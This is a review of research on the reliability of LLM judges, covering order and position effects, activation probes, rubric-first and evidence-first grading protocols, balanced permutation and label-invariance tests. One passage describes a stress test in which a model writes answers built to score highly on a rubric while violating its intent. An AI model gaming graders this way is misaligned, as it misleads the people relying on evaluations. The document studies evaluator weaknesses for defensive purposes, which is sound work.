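The closest evidence on judges themselves concerns order effects. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) asked whether a judge's activations during one comparison reveal that swapping the candidates would reverse the verdict. They tested three Qwen3 judges with thinking mode off, and Llama-3.1-8B, on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons. Each judge wrote brief reasons, then a confidence score from 0 to 100, then its verdict.

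Even when the reasons came first, swapping the order of the candidates reversed 31.5% to 50.4% of verdicts. Random noise doesn't account for this, since repeating 100 of the comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the candidates in them changed 19 to 47. The original verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping didn't change the verdict, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did.

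The probes used the activations just before the verdict to estimate the probability of a reversal. Their AUCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across the four judges, which was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than those of a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of the two verdicts, the lengths of the answers and the choice. Without retraining, the probes had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.85 on 1,802 comparisons from a second benchmark.

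A developer might use such a probe to decide which pairs need a second call in the opposite order. Shaik and colleagues did not test whether this would save anything, and it requires access to the model's activations.

The probe uses activations from after the judge has written its reasons, so the result cannot show that the judge had reached its verdict before writing them. The probe can predict reversals, but that does not show that the judge uses the same information.

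Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish information that a probe can decode, internal components that change the verdict when edited, and information that the judge used to decide. Evidence of the first two does not establish the third. By this standard, the prediction of order flips is evidence only that the information can be decoded. The steering test adds some evidence of causal influence, though the gap about the answer tokens remains.

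Their own results show that a judge's activations can contain much more information about which answer is better than its verdicts reflect. On LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part makes the worse answer look better, 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time, even when their verdicts were averaged over both answer orders. Probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Much of that came from surface features, since always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%. On JudgeBench, the probes had almost no advantage, scoring 54.8% compared with 54.5% for the averaged verdicts.

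These experiments support Singh's caution that the order of the text may not match the order of the decision. A judge is most likely to have decided early when the verdict is easy, and in those cases writing reasons also does little to improve agreement. On logic, math and code, the reasons can help produce the answer. Direct answers are worse on these tasks, and on logic the outcome is also harder to predict from early activations.

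A developer can test whether a judge's verdict depends on its written analysis without access to the judge's activations, as long as the system lets them insert text into the judge's reply. They keep the prompt and candidates fixed, replace the analysis with either dots or an analysis that favors the other candidate, and let the judge finish. If the verdict stays the same with the dots, it did not depend on the original analysis. If the verdict changes to match the substituted analysis, then the written analysis can affect the verdict, and so can a mistake in it.

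## Fixing the criteria before grading

A judge that writes its reasons after reading both candidates can choose standards that suit the one it already prefers. The judge in Shi and colleagues' arithmetic example did this when it praised detail with the candidates in one order and concision when the order was swapped. Rubric-first grading is meant to rule this out by having a person or a model write the criteria and their weights first and requiring the grades to follow from them.

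### From criteria to a verdict

The procedure has three steps:

1. Write a list of K criteria and give each criterion k a weight w_k for its importance.
2. Score the candidate on each criterion separately. Call these scores s_k.
3. Combine the scores with a fixed formula, usually the weighted average S = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k.

Ordinary code can do the third step, so the judge never gives an overall verdict that could be inconsistent with its own scores. If the criteria are yes-or-no questions, each s_k is 1 or 0, and S is the share of the total weight that belongs to criteria the candidate meets.

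Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The last two columns give two possible sets of weights.

| Criterion | Score for A | Score for B | Weights that favor accuracy | More even weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Completeness | 3 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Brevity | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A scores 4.1 to B's 3.7 with the weights that favor accuracy, but 3.3 to B's 4.1 with the more even weights. The scores on each criterion are the same in both cases, and either set of weights would look reasonable to a reader.

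A leads by two points on accuracy and trails by two on each of the other criteria, so

S(A) − S(B) = 2 × w_accuracy − 2 × w_completeness − 2 × w_brevity.

Because the weights add up to 1, A wins exactly when accuracy has more than half the weight. A judge that sets the weights after reading the answers can therefore choose either answer as the winner and defend the choice.

A judge can still adjust the scores after the weights are fixed. Under the weights that favor accuracy, a judge that leans towards B only has to raise B's accuracy score from 3 to 4 to bring B's total to 4.3, above A's 4.1. Concrete criteria leave less room for this, since "gives the correct dose" is less open to interpretation than "is accurate".

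### Who writes the criteria, and when

Criteria can come from people, from a model that has read only the task, or from a model that has also read the candidates. The first two stop the judge from choosing standards to suit a favorite, provided the people haven't read the candidates either. Criteria that a model writes after reading the candidates, as in Singh's structured judging, don't prevent this, even if they appear at the top of its reply.

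Fixing criteria before judging has a well-known precedent in research on human evaluators. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to evaluate male and female applicants for jobs such as police chief. Participants shifted their view of what the job required towards the credentials that the applicant of the favored sex happened to have, rather than crediting men and women with different strengths. When participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

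The commitment worked because it came before the information that could bias it. An LLM evaluation system can follow the same order by storing the judge's criteria before showing it the candidate answers. Telling a judge to "decide on your criteria first" in a prompt that already contains both answers is a weaker measure, because the answers can still influence the criteria it chooses.

In early systems, people wrote the criteria. In *G-Eval* (2023), Liu, Iter and colleagues gave GPT-4 a task description and a definition of the quality to score, such as coherence. The model expanded these into a list of evaluation steps, and the prompt for scoring each text included the same list. In *Prometheus* (2023), Kim, Shin and colleagues trained an open model with 13 billion parameters to follow a developer's own rubric. The prompt described what each score from 1 to 5 meant, and the model wrote feedback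 before giving a score. Both systems fixed the standard in advance, but a developer had to write a new one for each kind of task.

### Plans written for each task

Newer methods have the judge write its own standard for each question. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called EvalPlanner to write an evaluation plan, carry it out step by step, and then name the better of two answers. A plan can contain criteria, checks to run, or a reference answer. For example, when a question asked for two facts about a restaurant in a fixed format, the plan was to check that both facts were present and correct and that the answer contained nothing else.

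Let x be the task, a and b the candidates, z the plan, e its execution and y the verdict. Saha and colleagues model the verdict as

P(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e P(z | x) × P(e | z, x, a, b) × P(y | e, z, x, a, b).

The term for the plan, P(z | x), contains neither a nor b, so the plan should depend only on the task. When the researchers first generated training examples, they showed the model only the task when it wrote a plan. But the finished judge receives the task and both candidates in one prompt and writes everything in one reply, so its plan comes from P(z | x, a, b). The judge has been trained to write plans that look independent of the candidates, but nothing prevents the candidates from influencing them.

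To train the judge, the researchers took these steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers in which one is known to be worse, either because it answers an altered version of the question or because it reaches a wrong result in math.
2. Sample five plans for each question, and eight executions of each plan, four with the answers in each order.
3. Sort the executions by whether they end in the correct verdict.
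4. Fine-tune the model on correct examples, then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts and less likely to write the worse.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after training for two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta. On every benchmark except RewardBench, a judge gets credit for a pair only if it is right in both answer orders, so guessing would score 25%.

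| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-70B | EvalPlanner from Llama-3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B | EvalPlanner from Llama-3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (general mix) | 84.0 | 93.9 | 85.4 | 93.8 |
| FollowBenchEval (instructions with several constraints) | 44.4 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 65.4 |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors and distracting style) | 64.9 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 82.1 |
| JudgeBench (hard knowledge, reasoning, math and code) | 50.3 | 50.9 | 48.6 | 56.6 |

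The RM-Bench result is the most directly relevant to bias. On the benchmark's hardest part, where detailed and well-formatted answers can mislead a judge, the Llama-3.1 judge's score rose from 63.3% to 81.1%. The gains on FollowBenchEval also make sense, since a plan can list every constraint an answer has to meet.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the plan. In a smaller experiment on RewardBench, training the Llama-3.1 judge to give only a verdict raised its score from 84.0% to 86.2%. Fine-tuning it on plans and executions gave 86.8%, only 0.6 points more, and adding DPO brought it to 90.5%. Saha and colleagues define the DPO pairs so that the better and worse texts share the same plan. The standard DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two texts' log-probabilities, each measured against the starting model, so the plan's contribution cancels. The gain from DPO therefore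 probably came mostly from learning to carry out plans well. Training on both answer orders may also explain part of the improvement in consistency.

The form of the plan mattered more than having one. With plans restricted to a list of criteria, the fine-tuned judge scored 83.9%, no better than the untrained model. It scored 84.8% with a list of verification questions and the 86.8% above with free-form plans. A bare list like "accuracy, completeness, clarity" adds little if the judge would have considered those qualities anyway.

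Huang, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, found that judges with extended reasoning are still strongly biased by superficial qualities of the answers. Their method, PlanJudge, prompts a model to write an explicit evaluation plan before judging and needs no special training. They report that it significantly reduced these biases in models with and without extended reasoning, so planning seems to add something that longer reasoning does not.

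### What blind criteria leave out

Whoever writes a rubric from the task alone has to anticipate every way answers might differ. If two answers to a medical question both give the right diagnosis and a sensible treatment, a rubric that covers only those points scores them equally, even if one makes a dangerous omission.

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and have the judge write the criteria after comparing the answers. The judge first lists the main differences between the two answers, then writes weighted criteria for those differences, following a general guideline that the researchers call a meta-rubric. For each criterion, it gives a score v_k from −2 to 2, where a positive number means that the first answer is better. Code outside the judge then computes the weighted average, Σ w_k v_k / Σ w_k, where w_k is the weight of each criterion.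 The judge repeats the whole process with the answers swapped, and the system calls the pair equal if the two results contradict each other.

The researchers also tested versions of the system without some of these steps, keeping the same large Qwen3 model as the judge. The table shows percentage agreement with the benchmarks' labels. The second benchmark covers human preferences between answers in Chinese.

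| How the judge gets its criteria | RewardBench 2 | Chinese preferences |
|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| From the question and both answers, without listing differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| From the question, both answers and a list of differences | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| The full method, but with the original meta-rubric | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Letting the judge see the answers before writing criteria added 2.7 points on one benchmark and 5.1 on the other. Having it first list the differences between the answers added a little under two more points on each. These gains are too large to dismiss and are the best evidence against writing criteria before seeing the answers.

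The last row shows that going back to the meta-rubric's original wording lowered performance more than hiding the answers did. The researchers had improved that wording through an automated search, in which a model added, deleted and edited principles and kept the versions that agreed best with about 2,000 human preferences. The quality of the general standard, which is fixed before the judge reads anything, therefore matters at least as much as seeing the answers. The search may also have favored principles that work well when the judge can see both answers, which would put the blind version at a disadvantage.

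Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may form a preference as soon as both answers are visible, and that listing the differences first cannot fully prevent this. Their comparison measures only agreement, so it doesn't show whether criteria written after reading are easier to sway with a misleading label. Uhlmann and Cohen found that early commitment helped when criteria could be swayed this way.

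People also find it hard to settle criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who were building automatic checks for language-model outputs. As the participants graded outputs, they changed the criteria they were using, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some changes came after participants noticed a kind of error that nobody had foreseen, and a strict rule against revision would have kept that error out of the rubric.

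One solution is to revise the rubric using other answers to the same question. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write a first rubric from the question alone, with yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 3. They used it to score a pool of sample answers from other models and took the two best. A model then identified what distinguished these two answers and revised the rubric to include it. The researchers repeated this up to four times. In one medical case, two strong sample answers tied until the model added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

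The finished rubric was then used to grade new answers that had not been used to write it. The table shows how often its scores matched GPT-4.1's preference over 1,000 questions.

| How the rubric was built | Pairs of stronger answers (%) | Pairs of weaker answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One comparison of good answers | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One comparison of excellent answers | 45.8 | 66.7 |
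| Four comparisons of excellent answers | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four comparisons of excellent and more varied answers | 47.9 | 69.8 |

Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, and yes-or-no criteria produce many ties between good answers, so figures below 50% don't mean that the rubric did worse than chance. The improvement on stronger answers, from 40.3% to 49.2%, is about what one would expect if the first rubric was too coarse to separate them. GPT-4.1 both proposed the rubrics and supplied the preferences used as the correct answers, so the result shows closer agreement with one model's preferences and gives little evidence about people's.

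This approach keeps most of the protection of a blind rubric. The rubric's writer has read other answers but not the ones being graded, and so cannot tailor the criteria to favor one of them. A team that expects its criteria to drift could do the same by hand, revising the rubric on a practice set and then freezing it. If the team changes a criterion partway through the real grading, it has to regrade the earlier answers, or candidates will face different standards depending on when they were graded.

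A rubric used for many questions can't adapt to each one. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods for producing such reusable criteria and found that none was best on every measure. AgentEval, which works from a description of the task, led on agreement between different judges and on stability when the researchers reworded the criteria. Auto-Rubric, which learns criteria from examples of human preferences, led on predicting those preferences and on giving the same verdict when a judge repeated a comparison. Because only one method of each kind led, this is weak evidence about blind criteria in general, but it shows that the most stable rubric on one test may not be the most accurate.

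### Order effects inside the rubric

When a judge grades each candidate in a separate call, there is no candidate order to swap, but the order of the rubric's items can still affect the score.

A judge with a five-point rubric picks one of five descriptions, as in a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether six open models favor options in certain positions on the list. They rearranged the options so that every score appeared equally often in every position, which means an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions at close to equal rates.

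These tendencies can change which answer scores highest. The researchers had each judge score four candidates per question in two ways, ten times with the options in the usual order and once in each of ten different orders, and averaged the scores for each method. The top candidate differed between the two methods on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, it differed on 21% to 38%.

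Some of these changes may be broken ties rather than true reversals. The researchers set the judges to give their most likely reply, so ten readings in the same order produce nearly identical scores. Two good candidates can easily tie at 4, and averaging over different orders may separate them by a fraction of a point. This would help explain why a judge with almost no overall lean still changed its winner so often. Either way, anyone using the scores to pick a single answer would end up with a different one.

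The judges wrote detailed feedback before each score in these tests, so giving reasons first did not remove the effect. Changes to the prompt didn't remove it either. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced the spread between places by only 1%, and asking it to check the answer step by step reduced it by 8%. Rewriting the list as prose increased the spread by 21%. Showing the judge two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it most, by 34%.

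The order of the criteria also matters when a judge scores several in one call. Xu and colleagues found that a criterion's position in the list had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Averaged over criteria, the gap between the best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and the largest single gap was 0.80 points. Shifts of that size could decide the winner in the weighted example above. Scoring each criterion in its own call avoids this problem but needs more calls.

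Even the order and labels of the scores in a rubric can change a judge's grades. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the wording of the score descriptions but reversed or shuffled their order, or replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. Each change altered between 16% and 28% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset. Smaller judges usually changed more of their scores. Qwen3-8B changed 46% on one dataset when the list ran from 5 down to 1.

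Most of GPT-4o's changes were small, averaging 0.16 to 0.34 points across all answers, and they did not necessarily make it less accurate. On one dataset, its rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 with the usual ascending list and 0.584 with the descending one. A developer therefore can't assume that the conventional layout is correct and every departure from it is an error. But scores from different layouts are not directly comparable, so a rubric needs a fixed layout as well as fixed wording.

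### Balanced permutation

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose extends the swap test to longer lists. With two candidates, judging in both orders puts each one in each place once. With five score options, the researchers use ten orders:

- five rotations of the ascending list: 1 2 3 4 5, then 2 3 4 5 1, then 3 4 5 1 2, and so on;
- five rotations of the descending list: 5 4 3 2 1, then 4 3 2 1 5, then 3 2 1 5 4, and so on.

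Across the ten orders, each score appears exactly twice in each position. The judge scores the answer once with each order, and the system averages the ten results. A scale with n options takes 2n calls.

A simple model shows why this works. Suppose that without any order effect the judge would choose score s with probability q(s), and that being in place p adds a fixed amount d(p) to the probability of whichever score is there. The amounts d(1) to d(5) must add up to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Averaged over orders in which s appears equally often in every place, the probability of s is

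q(s) + (d(1) + d(2) + d(3) + d(4) + d(5)) / 5 = q(s).

In practice, the effect of a place may depend on the answer and on the neighboring options, so the cancellation is only approximate.

The researchers tested whether balanced permutation makes scores more accurate by comparing it with ten readings in the usual order, using human ratings of stories and news summaries. Across six judges and two datasets, balanced permutation correlated significantly better with the human ratings in 8 of 12 cases and was never significantly worse. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083. The gains went mostly to judges with a strong order effect, because removing the effect can't help much if a judge barely has one. Balanced permutation also doesn't correct other errors.

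Ten random orders did about as well as the balanced set in 10 of the 12 cases, so exact balance was usually unnecessary. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%, while ten readings in the same order gave only 8%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from varying the order rather than from repetition.

This also resolves an apparent conflict with Li and colleagues, who advise against shuffling the score descriptions because it tended to lower accuracy. They scored each answer with only one shuffled list, which leaves the order effect in place and may make the scale harder to follow. Averaging over several shuffled lists cancels much of the order effect.

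Grading two candidates on three criteria, with a separate call for each criterion, takes six calls. Balanced permutation raises this to 60, and using three orders per criterion reduces it to 18. Plain pairwise judging in both orders, the baseline, takes two calls, and none of these studies tests whether the longer procedure beats it on agreement.

### Whether the verdict follows the criteria

Fixing criteria in advance is useful only if the judge applies them. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote specific criteria. A small Qwen model judged whether answers met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the model's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. The classifier scored above 0.5 on standard measures,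 and sometimes above 0.8, even after adjusting for the unequal numbers of passes and failures.

This result doesn't necessarily mean the judge is at fault, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most answers will pass "uses clear language", but few will pass "names the exact starting dose of a second-line drug", and a classifier can learn this difference.

The researchers therefore ran two further tests. In one, they kept the criterion the same and had another model write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the other, they kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion's meaning. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

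A correct judge would not always change its verdict in the second test. An answer that never mentions a dose, for example, fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose". The small model that wrote the reversed answers and criteria may also have made mistakes, although the researchers checked its work by hand. Even so, such mistakes are unlikely to account for the 37.7% rate in the first test, which suggests that this judge often passed or failed an answer for reasons unrelated to the criterion. The study used a single judge with 7 billion parameters, so larger models may do much better. A developer can run the same check on a few dozen criteria by writing one answer that clearly meets each criterion and one that clearly doesn't, then counting how often the judge passes the first and fails the second.

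A judge may also follow the wording of a criterion and miss its purpose. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a judge using a rubric for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return period, although the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. To measure this weakness, the researchers had one model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent. A second model, which saw neither the score nor the method of attack, checked whether each high-scoring answer did violate the intent. With the original criteria, 46.4% of attempts both scored highly and violated the intent.

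The researchers then edited the criteria, for instance by adding descriptions of what the judge should not reward, or by capping the score for answers with a particular fault. This lowered the share to 36.0%, while agreement between judges hardly changed, going from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Judges had therefore agreed about as well under criteria that were easier to exploit.

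## Recording evidence before the verdict

A judge with a fixed rubric can still pass or fail an answer for reasons unrelated to the criterion, as the small Qwen model often did on HealthBench. Evidence-first protocols try to prevent this by making the LLM judge write down what it found in the candidate answers, such as strengths, errors or quotations, before it gives a verdict. Unless otherwise noted, the final call in the protocols in this section can read the original answers as well as the notes.

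### Evidence before scores

In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed an early version in which the judge wrote its "evaluation evidence" before scoring each answer. Under the usual prompt at the time, the judge gave two scores on the first line and an explanation below them. The evidence was a free-form explanation written with both answers in view, so the method closely resembles writing reasons first. Wang and colleagues also sampled three such replies and averaged each answer's scores.

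The table shows the percentage of 80 questions on which the judge matched the majority of three human annotators.

| Judge | Scores first | Evidence first, one reply | Evidence first, average of three replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52.7 | 56.5 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT | 44.4 | 52.6 | 53.2 |

Moving the evidence to the front cost nothing extra. It gained GPT-4 about three questions and ChatGPT six or seven.

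Order inconsistency fell much more. For ChatGPT, it dropped from 82.5% with scores first to 35.0% with three averaged evidence-first replies. Wang and colleagues give no figure for a single evidence-first reply, so some of this drop may come from averaging. The drop was smaller when they asked ChatGPT to name a winner or call the answers the same, from 50.0% without evidence to 42.5% with three evidence-first replies.

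They also used disagreement between the replies to find doubtful questions. With three replies in each answer order, every question has six verdicts. If p(v) is the share of the six that say v (win, tie or loss), the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

is zero when all six agree and grows as they split. Sending the 20% of questions with the highest entropy to people raised GPT-4's agreement from 62.5% to 73.8%. However, the people's majority verdict was also the reference answer, so each of those 16 questions automatically counted as correct. Handing over 16 questions at random would have raised agreement to about 70%, so choosing them by entropy added roughly four points.

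More recent judges may gain less from being asked for evidence. In Singh's experiment, structured judging, in which the judge can still see the answers, gave results close to those of standard judging.

### Analyzing each answer alone

A judge can note the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) read 100 wrong verdicts from a judge that had first listed the strengths and weaknesses of both answers. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it.

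They suspect that side-by-side comparison draws the judge's attention to superficial qualities, such as fluency. Their method, PREPAIR, keeps the answers apart while the judge writes its notes:

1. One call reads the task and the first answer, and explains that answer's quality and main drawbacks.
2. Another call does the same for the second answer.
3. A final call receives the task, both answers and both explanations, and picks the better answer.

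In one case, the task was to give an example of artificial intelligence. One answer listed many applications and the other described a robotic vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the list for its breadth when it compared the two directly. When it analyzed each answer alone, it wrote that the task asked for a single example, and it chose the vacuum cleaner.

The table shows agreement in percent on 319 pairs from the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction. In the last column, the judge scored each answer separately and the higher-scoring answer won.

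| Judge | Plain comparison | Reasons first, both answers in view | Separate analyses, then comparison | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1 | 31.7 | 54.2 | 52.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8 | 41.1 | 53.6 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 50.5 | 70.8 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0 | 63.0 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 | 87.8 |

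Writing reasons while looking at both answers lowered agreement for four of the six judges. Analyzing each answer separately raised it for all six, but the gain was smaller for better judges, and for GPT-4o it was only one pair out of 319. On LLMBar's 100 ordinary pairs, separate analysis lowered agreement by one to four points for five judges and raised it by two for GPT-4o-mini. Separate analysis therefore seems most useful for weaker judges when answers look better than they are.

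Jeong and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge wrote two explanations while reading both answers together. It did much worse for the weaker judges, reaching only 37.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers conclude that reading the answers separately produces the gain. But in the published prompts, the final call in this version receives only the explanations, while the final call in PREPAIR also receives the answers, which may account for some of the difference.

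An evaluator can combine separate analyses with criteria it writes for each task. On the same adversarial pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 53.9% with its own criteria alone, 54.2% with separate analyses alone and 58.3% with both.

The study did not measure order inconsistency, only agreement. Its results support using separate notes to guard against attractive but wrong answers, but they don't show whether the notes reduce order effects.

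The method takes three calls for a single pair, but a system can store each analysis and reuse it. Comparing every pair among n candidates in both orders takes n(n − 1) calls, and the analyses add only n more. For ten candidates, that is 100 calls instead of 90.

### Proof-Before-Preference

Tapwal and colleagues designed a stricter protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, for comparing two summaries of a document. It has three turns:

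1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each of four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Every note must quote or cite the passage that supports it, and the judge may not name a winner. The notes are then locked.
2. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the locked notes.
3. The scores are added up, with equal weights unless the developer sets others, and the totals determine the ranking. The judge's justification must refer to the locked notes.

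The researchers compared this with two one-call prompts. In the direct prompt, they asked the judge for a verdict and a brief explanation, and in the criteria prompt, they told it to evaluate the same four qualities before deciding. All three protocols allow a tie.

### Cue invariance and the label tests

The protocol is meant to make verdicts depend on the summaries and not on labels attached to them. Tapwal and colleagues call this property cue invariance. Let X be the document and the two summaries, C any cue that is not evidence of quality, r the ranking and e the explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if, for fixed X,

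P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

and the average of any measured property φ of the explanation also stays the same:

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X].

A judge violates the first condition if a label changes its verdicts, and the second if a label changes its justifications, even when the verdicts stay the same. Cue invariance is necessary for a trustworthy judge but not sufficient, because a judge that ignores every label can still misread the summaries.

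To test this, the researchers kept the texts fixed and varied the labels, which attributed each summary to either an LLM or an older machine-learning method.

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| True | Summary 1 labeled as the LLM's, summary 2 as the older method's |
| Flipped | The same labels the other way round |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
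| Reveal-after | Flipped labels for the first verdict, then the true labels and a chance to revise it |

In most tests, one LLM wrote both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. The "true" labels for these pairs therefore serve as a fixed reference but are not literally true. Two people independently checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged 1,000 pairs each. The direct prompt allowed ties but produced none in any condition. The table gives the other results in percent.

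| Judge | Criteria prompt: ties, blind | Criteria prompt: ties, true labels | Proof-Before-Preference: ties, blind | Proof-Before-Preference: ties, true labels | Changed after reveal: direct | Changed after reveal: criteria | Changed after reveal: Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.0 | 21.5 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4 | 19.8 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 78 | 80 | 5 |
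| Mistral-7B | 71.0 | 7.6 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.8 | 10.3 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr-7B | 73.5 | 12.8 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 82 | 80 | 15 |

Under Proof-Before-Preference, judges declared ties on 82% to 94% of the blind pairs and continued to do so when labels appeared. They changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts after seeing the true labels, compared with 76% to 85% under the direct prompt.

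It is less clear that the one-call judges treated the labels as true. With the direct prompt, they chose summary 1 on 75% to 100% of pairs both when the labels were true and when they were flipped, whereas a judge that favored the "LLM" label would have switched to summary 2. With the criteria prompt, flipping the labels changed each judge's share for summary 1 by at most about two percentage points. So the presence of labels affected these judges' choices, but which summary carried which label made little difference. The researchers randomized the order of presentation, which should have canceled a simple preference for the first slot, so the pattern remains unexplained.

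The reveal test has a similar ambiguity. A judge that receives corrected labels may treat the correction as a request to change its answer. The study has no condition in which the judge is asked again without corrected labels, so it can't separate the effect of the labels from a general tendency to revise.

### How much of the gain is readiness to tie?

A tie is the right answer for pairs with equal content, so a judge that always answered "tie" would score perfectly on every test above. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol makes judges more likely to abstain when two summaries are nearly equivalent.

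A simple model can show whether this explains the whole result. Suppose each comparison produces a number D, the apparent lead of summary 1. When the summaries are equally good, D follows a standard normal distribution. The judge names a winner if D is more than t from zero and otherwise calls a tie. Labels add a fixed amount b to D.

With the direct prompt, Llama-3.1-8B never tied, so t = 0. It chose summary 1 on 47% of pairs without labels and 86% with true labels. That gives b ≈ 1.16. Under Proof-Before-Preference it tied on 92.4% of blind pairs, which requires t ≈ 1.77. If the protocol had only widened the range that counts as a tie, adding the labels should have reduced the share of ties to

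Φ(1.77 − 1.16) − Φ(−1.77 − 1.16) ≈ 0.73,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Summary 1 should have won about 27% of pairs. In fact the share of ties was 92.0%, and summary 1 won 4.2%.

Readiness to tie can therefore explain the blind results, but probably not the stability once labels appeared, since judges using the criteria prompt also tied often on blind pairs and then mostly stopped when they saw labels.

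The stability may come mostly from the whole-number scores rather than the quoted evidence. Two summaries with the same content will often get the same scores on all four criteria. A label then has to move a score by a full point to break the tie, and any smaller effect is lost in rounding. Running the scoring turn without the notes would show which part of the protocol matters, but the study doesn't do this.

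It also doesn't show whether judges using the protocol can still recognize a better summary. The researchers compared LLM summaries with ones that older methods had assembled from the document's own sentences, and the judges preferred the LLM's on 97% to 100% of pairs. But they don't report these results by protocol or include ties. If Proof-Before-Preference also produced ties on many of these pairs, its verdicts would be stable but would often fail to identify the better summary.

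Two further tests changed the style of one summary. One test padded it with redundant text, and the other made its tone more confident. The share of verdicts favoring the altered summary rose by at most 2 percentage points under Proof-Before-Preference, 4 to 11 under the direct prompt and 8 to 14 under the criteria prompt. Naming criteria in the prompt thus made the judges easier to sway than the direct prompt did, possibly because a judge can count padding as completeness and a confident tone as fluency.

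### What the prompts actually ask for

The published prompts weaken the comparison between protocols. The criteria prompt's output format lists the verdict before the explanation. A model that fills in the fields in order gives its verdict before it writes anything about the criteria, so the prompt isn't really a commit-then-judge protocol. A fairer comparison would have the model write notes on each criterion first and give its verdict at the end of the same reply.

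The Proof-Before-Preference template tells the judge to use only its locked notes, but it also includes the document, both summaries and their labels. The judge can see the labels while it writes its notes and can look back at the summaries, so the lock depends on the judge following instructions. This lets the judge recover details missing from its notes, but the results don't show what happens when a system enforces the lock.

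The study reports one run per condition and no confidence intervals. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error on a percentage is about three points at most, so chance can't explain the large differences in ties. It is less certain whether the results hold for other tasks, prompts and judges, especially larger judges.

Larger models may gain less from recording evidence first. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models below 32 billion parameters generally have the most severe position bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that order flips on LLMBar fell from 32.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to between 11.7% and 14.7% for the much stronger MiniMax models.

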